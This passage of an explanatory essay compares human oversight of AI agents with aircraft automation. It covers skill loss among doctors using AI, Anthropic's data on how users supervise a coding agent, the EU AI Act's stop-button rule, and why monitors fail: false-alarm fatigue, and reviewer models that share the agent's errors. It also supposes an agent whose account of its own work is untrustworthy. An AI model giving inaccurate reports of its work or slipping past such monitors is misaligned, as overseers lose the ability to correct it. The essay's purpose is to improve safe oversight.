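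Factors other than AI may explain the fall in the detection rate. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, and they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could be responsible. However, more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate.

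A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
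| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers had adjusted for differences such as patients' age, neither group's results after the tool was removed differed significantly from its results before the tool was introduced. The inexperienced doctors did better with the tool but did not clearly keep the gain. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, which is closer to what happens when a system fails.

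The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, which seems fair. Neither study tested a sudden handover, and spotting polyps is a different skill from repairing a database at night.

People may also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied users of its coding agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That could be sensible, but pilots' minds wander more when the autopilot is on, and the interruption rate doesn't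 show how many errors people missed.

The shop's cheapest form of practice would be to put the agent in proposal mode for a few hours each month and let the staff do the work. Varying the faults and their timing, as in the propeller aircraft experiment, would be better.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them for human oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override its decisions. They must also have a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the text reproduced by activemind.legal. Under Article 26, the organisation using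 the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The stop requirement resembles the minimal risk condition for automated cars, but Article 14 does not define a safe state or require reduced modes, a list of lost functions or a minimum warning time. A company could install a stop button that leaves a database half converted and argue about whether that state was safe. The duty to stay "aware" of automation bias is even weaker, because awareness does little to help people watch for rare events. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

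These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, though a similar agent with a safety role in a power grid might.

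### Where the comparison breaks down

**Many AI errors set off no alarm.** If version 418 had charged every customer twice, the payments would all have gone through, the failure rate would have stayed normal and the agent would have kept full control. Aircraft have this problem too, as the two frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 showed. But it is harder to anticipate these errors in AI agents, because there is no complete list of ways to misunderstand an instruction, as there is of the quantities an aircraft needs to measure.

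The shop can check results as well as faults, for example by comparing the money it receives with the orders it ships. People can also inspect a sample of the agent's changes. Making the alarms more sensitive is less attractive. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a week and four are harmful, a monitor that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 23 alarms, 20 of them false. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

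**Copies of a model make similar errors.** Companies often have one model check another's work. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer that independently misses one error in 20 would let through one harmful change in 20,000 attempts. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and misses half of its errors, it would let through one in 2,000.

Using a different company's model may not help as much as it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Airbus reduces the risk of shared errors by using different hardware and separate programming teams, but language models learn from much of the same text. A simple program that adds up payments and orders is likely to fail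 in different ways from a language model.

**No one has certified an agent's envelope.** Test pilots can grade alternate law because a flight envelope has measurable boundaries, but an agent's tasks have none, and its behaviour may change whenever the developer updates the model. The shop can still restrict what the agent does, for instance by capping deletions at 100 records an hour. This limits the damage from a single mistake but does not show that the agent's decisions are good, and the shop would have to repeat its tests after each update. The lack of a certified envelope seems the hardest objection to answer, because the case for an aircraft's reduced mode rests on evidence that the aircraft is safe in that mode.

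**The person may be worse at the job than the agent.** METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Handing a difficult repair to a tired engineer at 02:40 could therefore make things worse. Designers of very unstable fighters faced the same problem and gave the job to a backup computer rather than the pilot.

The agent could hand over decisions instead of the work. The engineer doesn't need to be better than the agent at repairing databases to decide whether the shop should stop taking payments or risk charging some customers twice. But the engineer needs an accurate description of the options to decide well, and the agent's description is suspect after a mismatch with the log.

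It is often better for the agent to stop safely and hand over later. Once the agent is disconnected, version 417 can run for about 15 hours before storage fills up. That leaves plenty of time if the engineer answers within ten minutes and needs three hours to understand what happened, and a colleague can take over in the morning. If the frozen system could run for only one hour, the engineer would not have enough time, so the shop should either extend that period or keep a second, simpler program that can free up storage by itself.

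Stopping doesn't help if doing nothing causes harm. If an intruder is copying customer records, freezing all changes also blocks the changes that would stop the intruder. The safest option might then be to take the whole shop offline and accept the lost sales. The company has to make that choice in advance and give the monitor the power to carry it out, because the intruder could finish before anyone reads the message.
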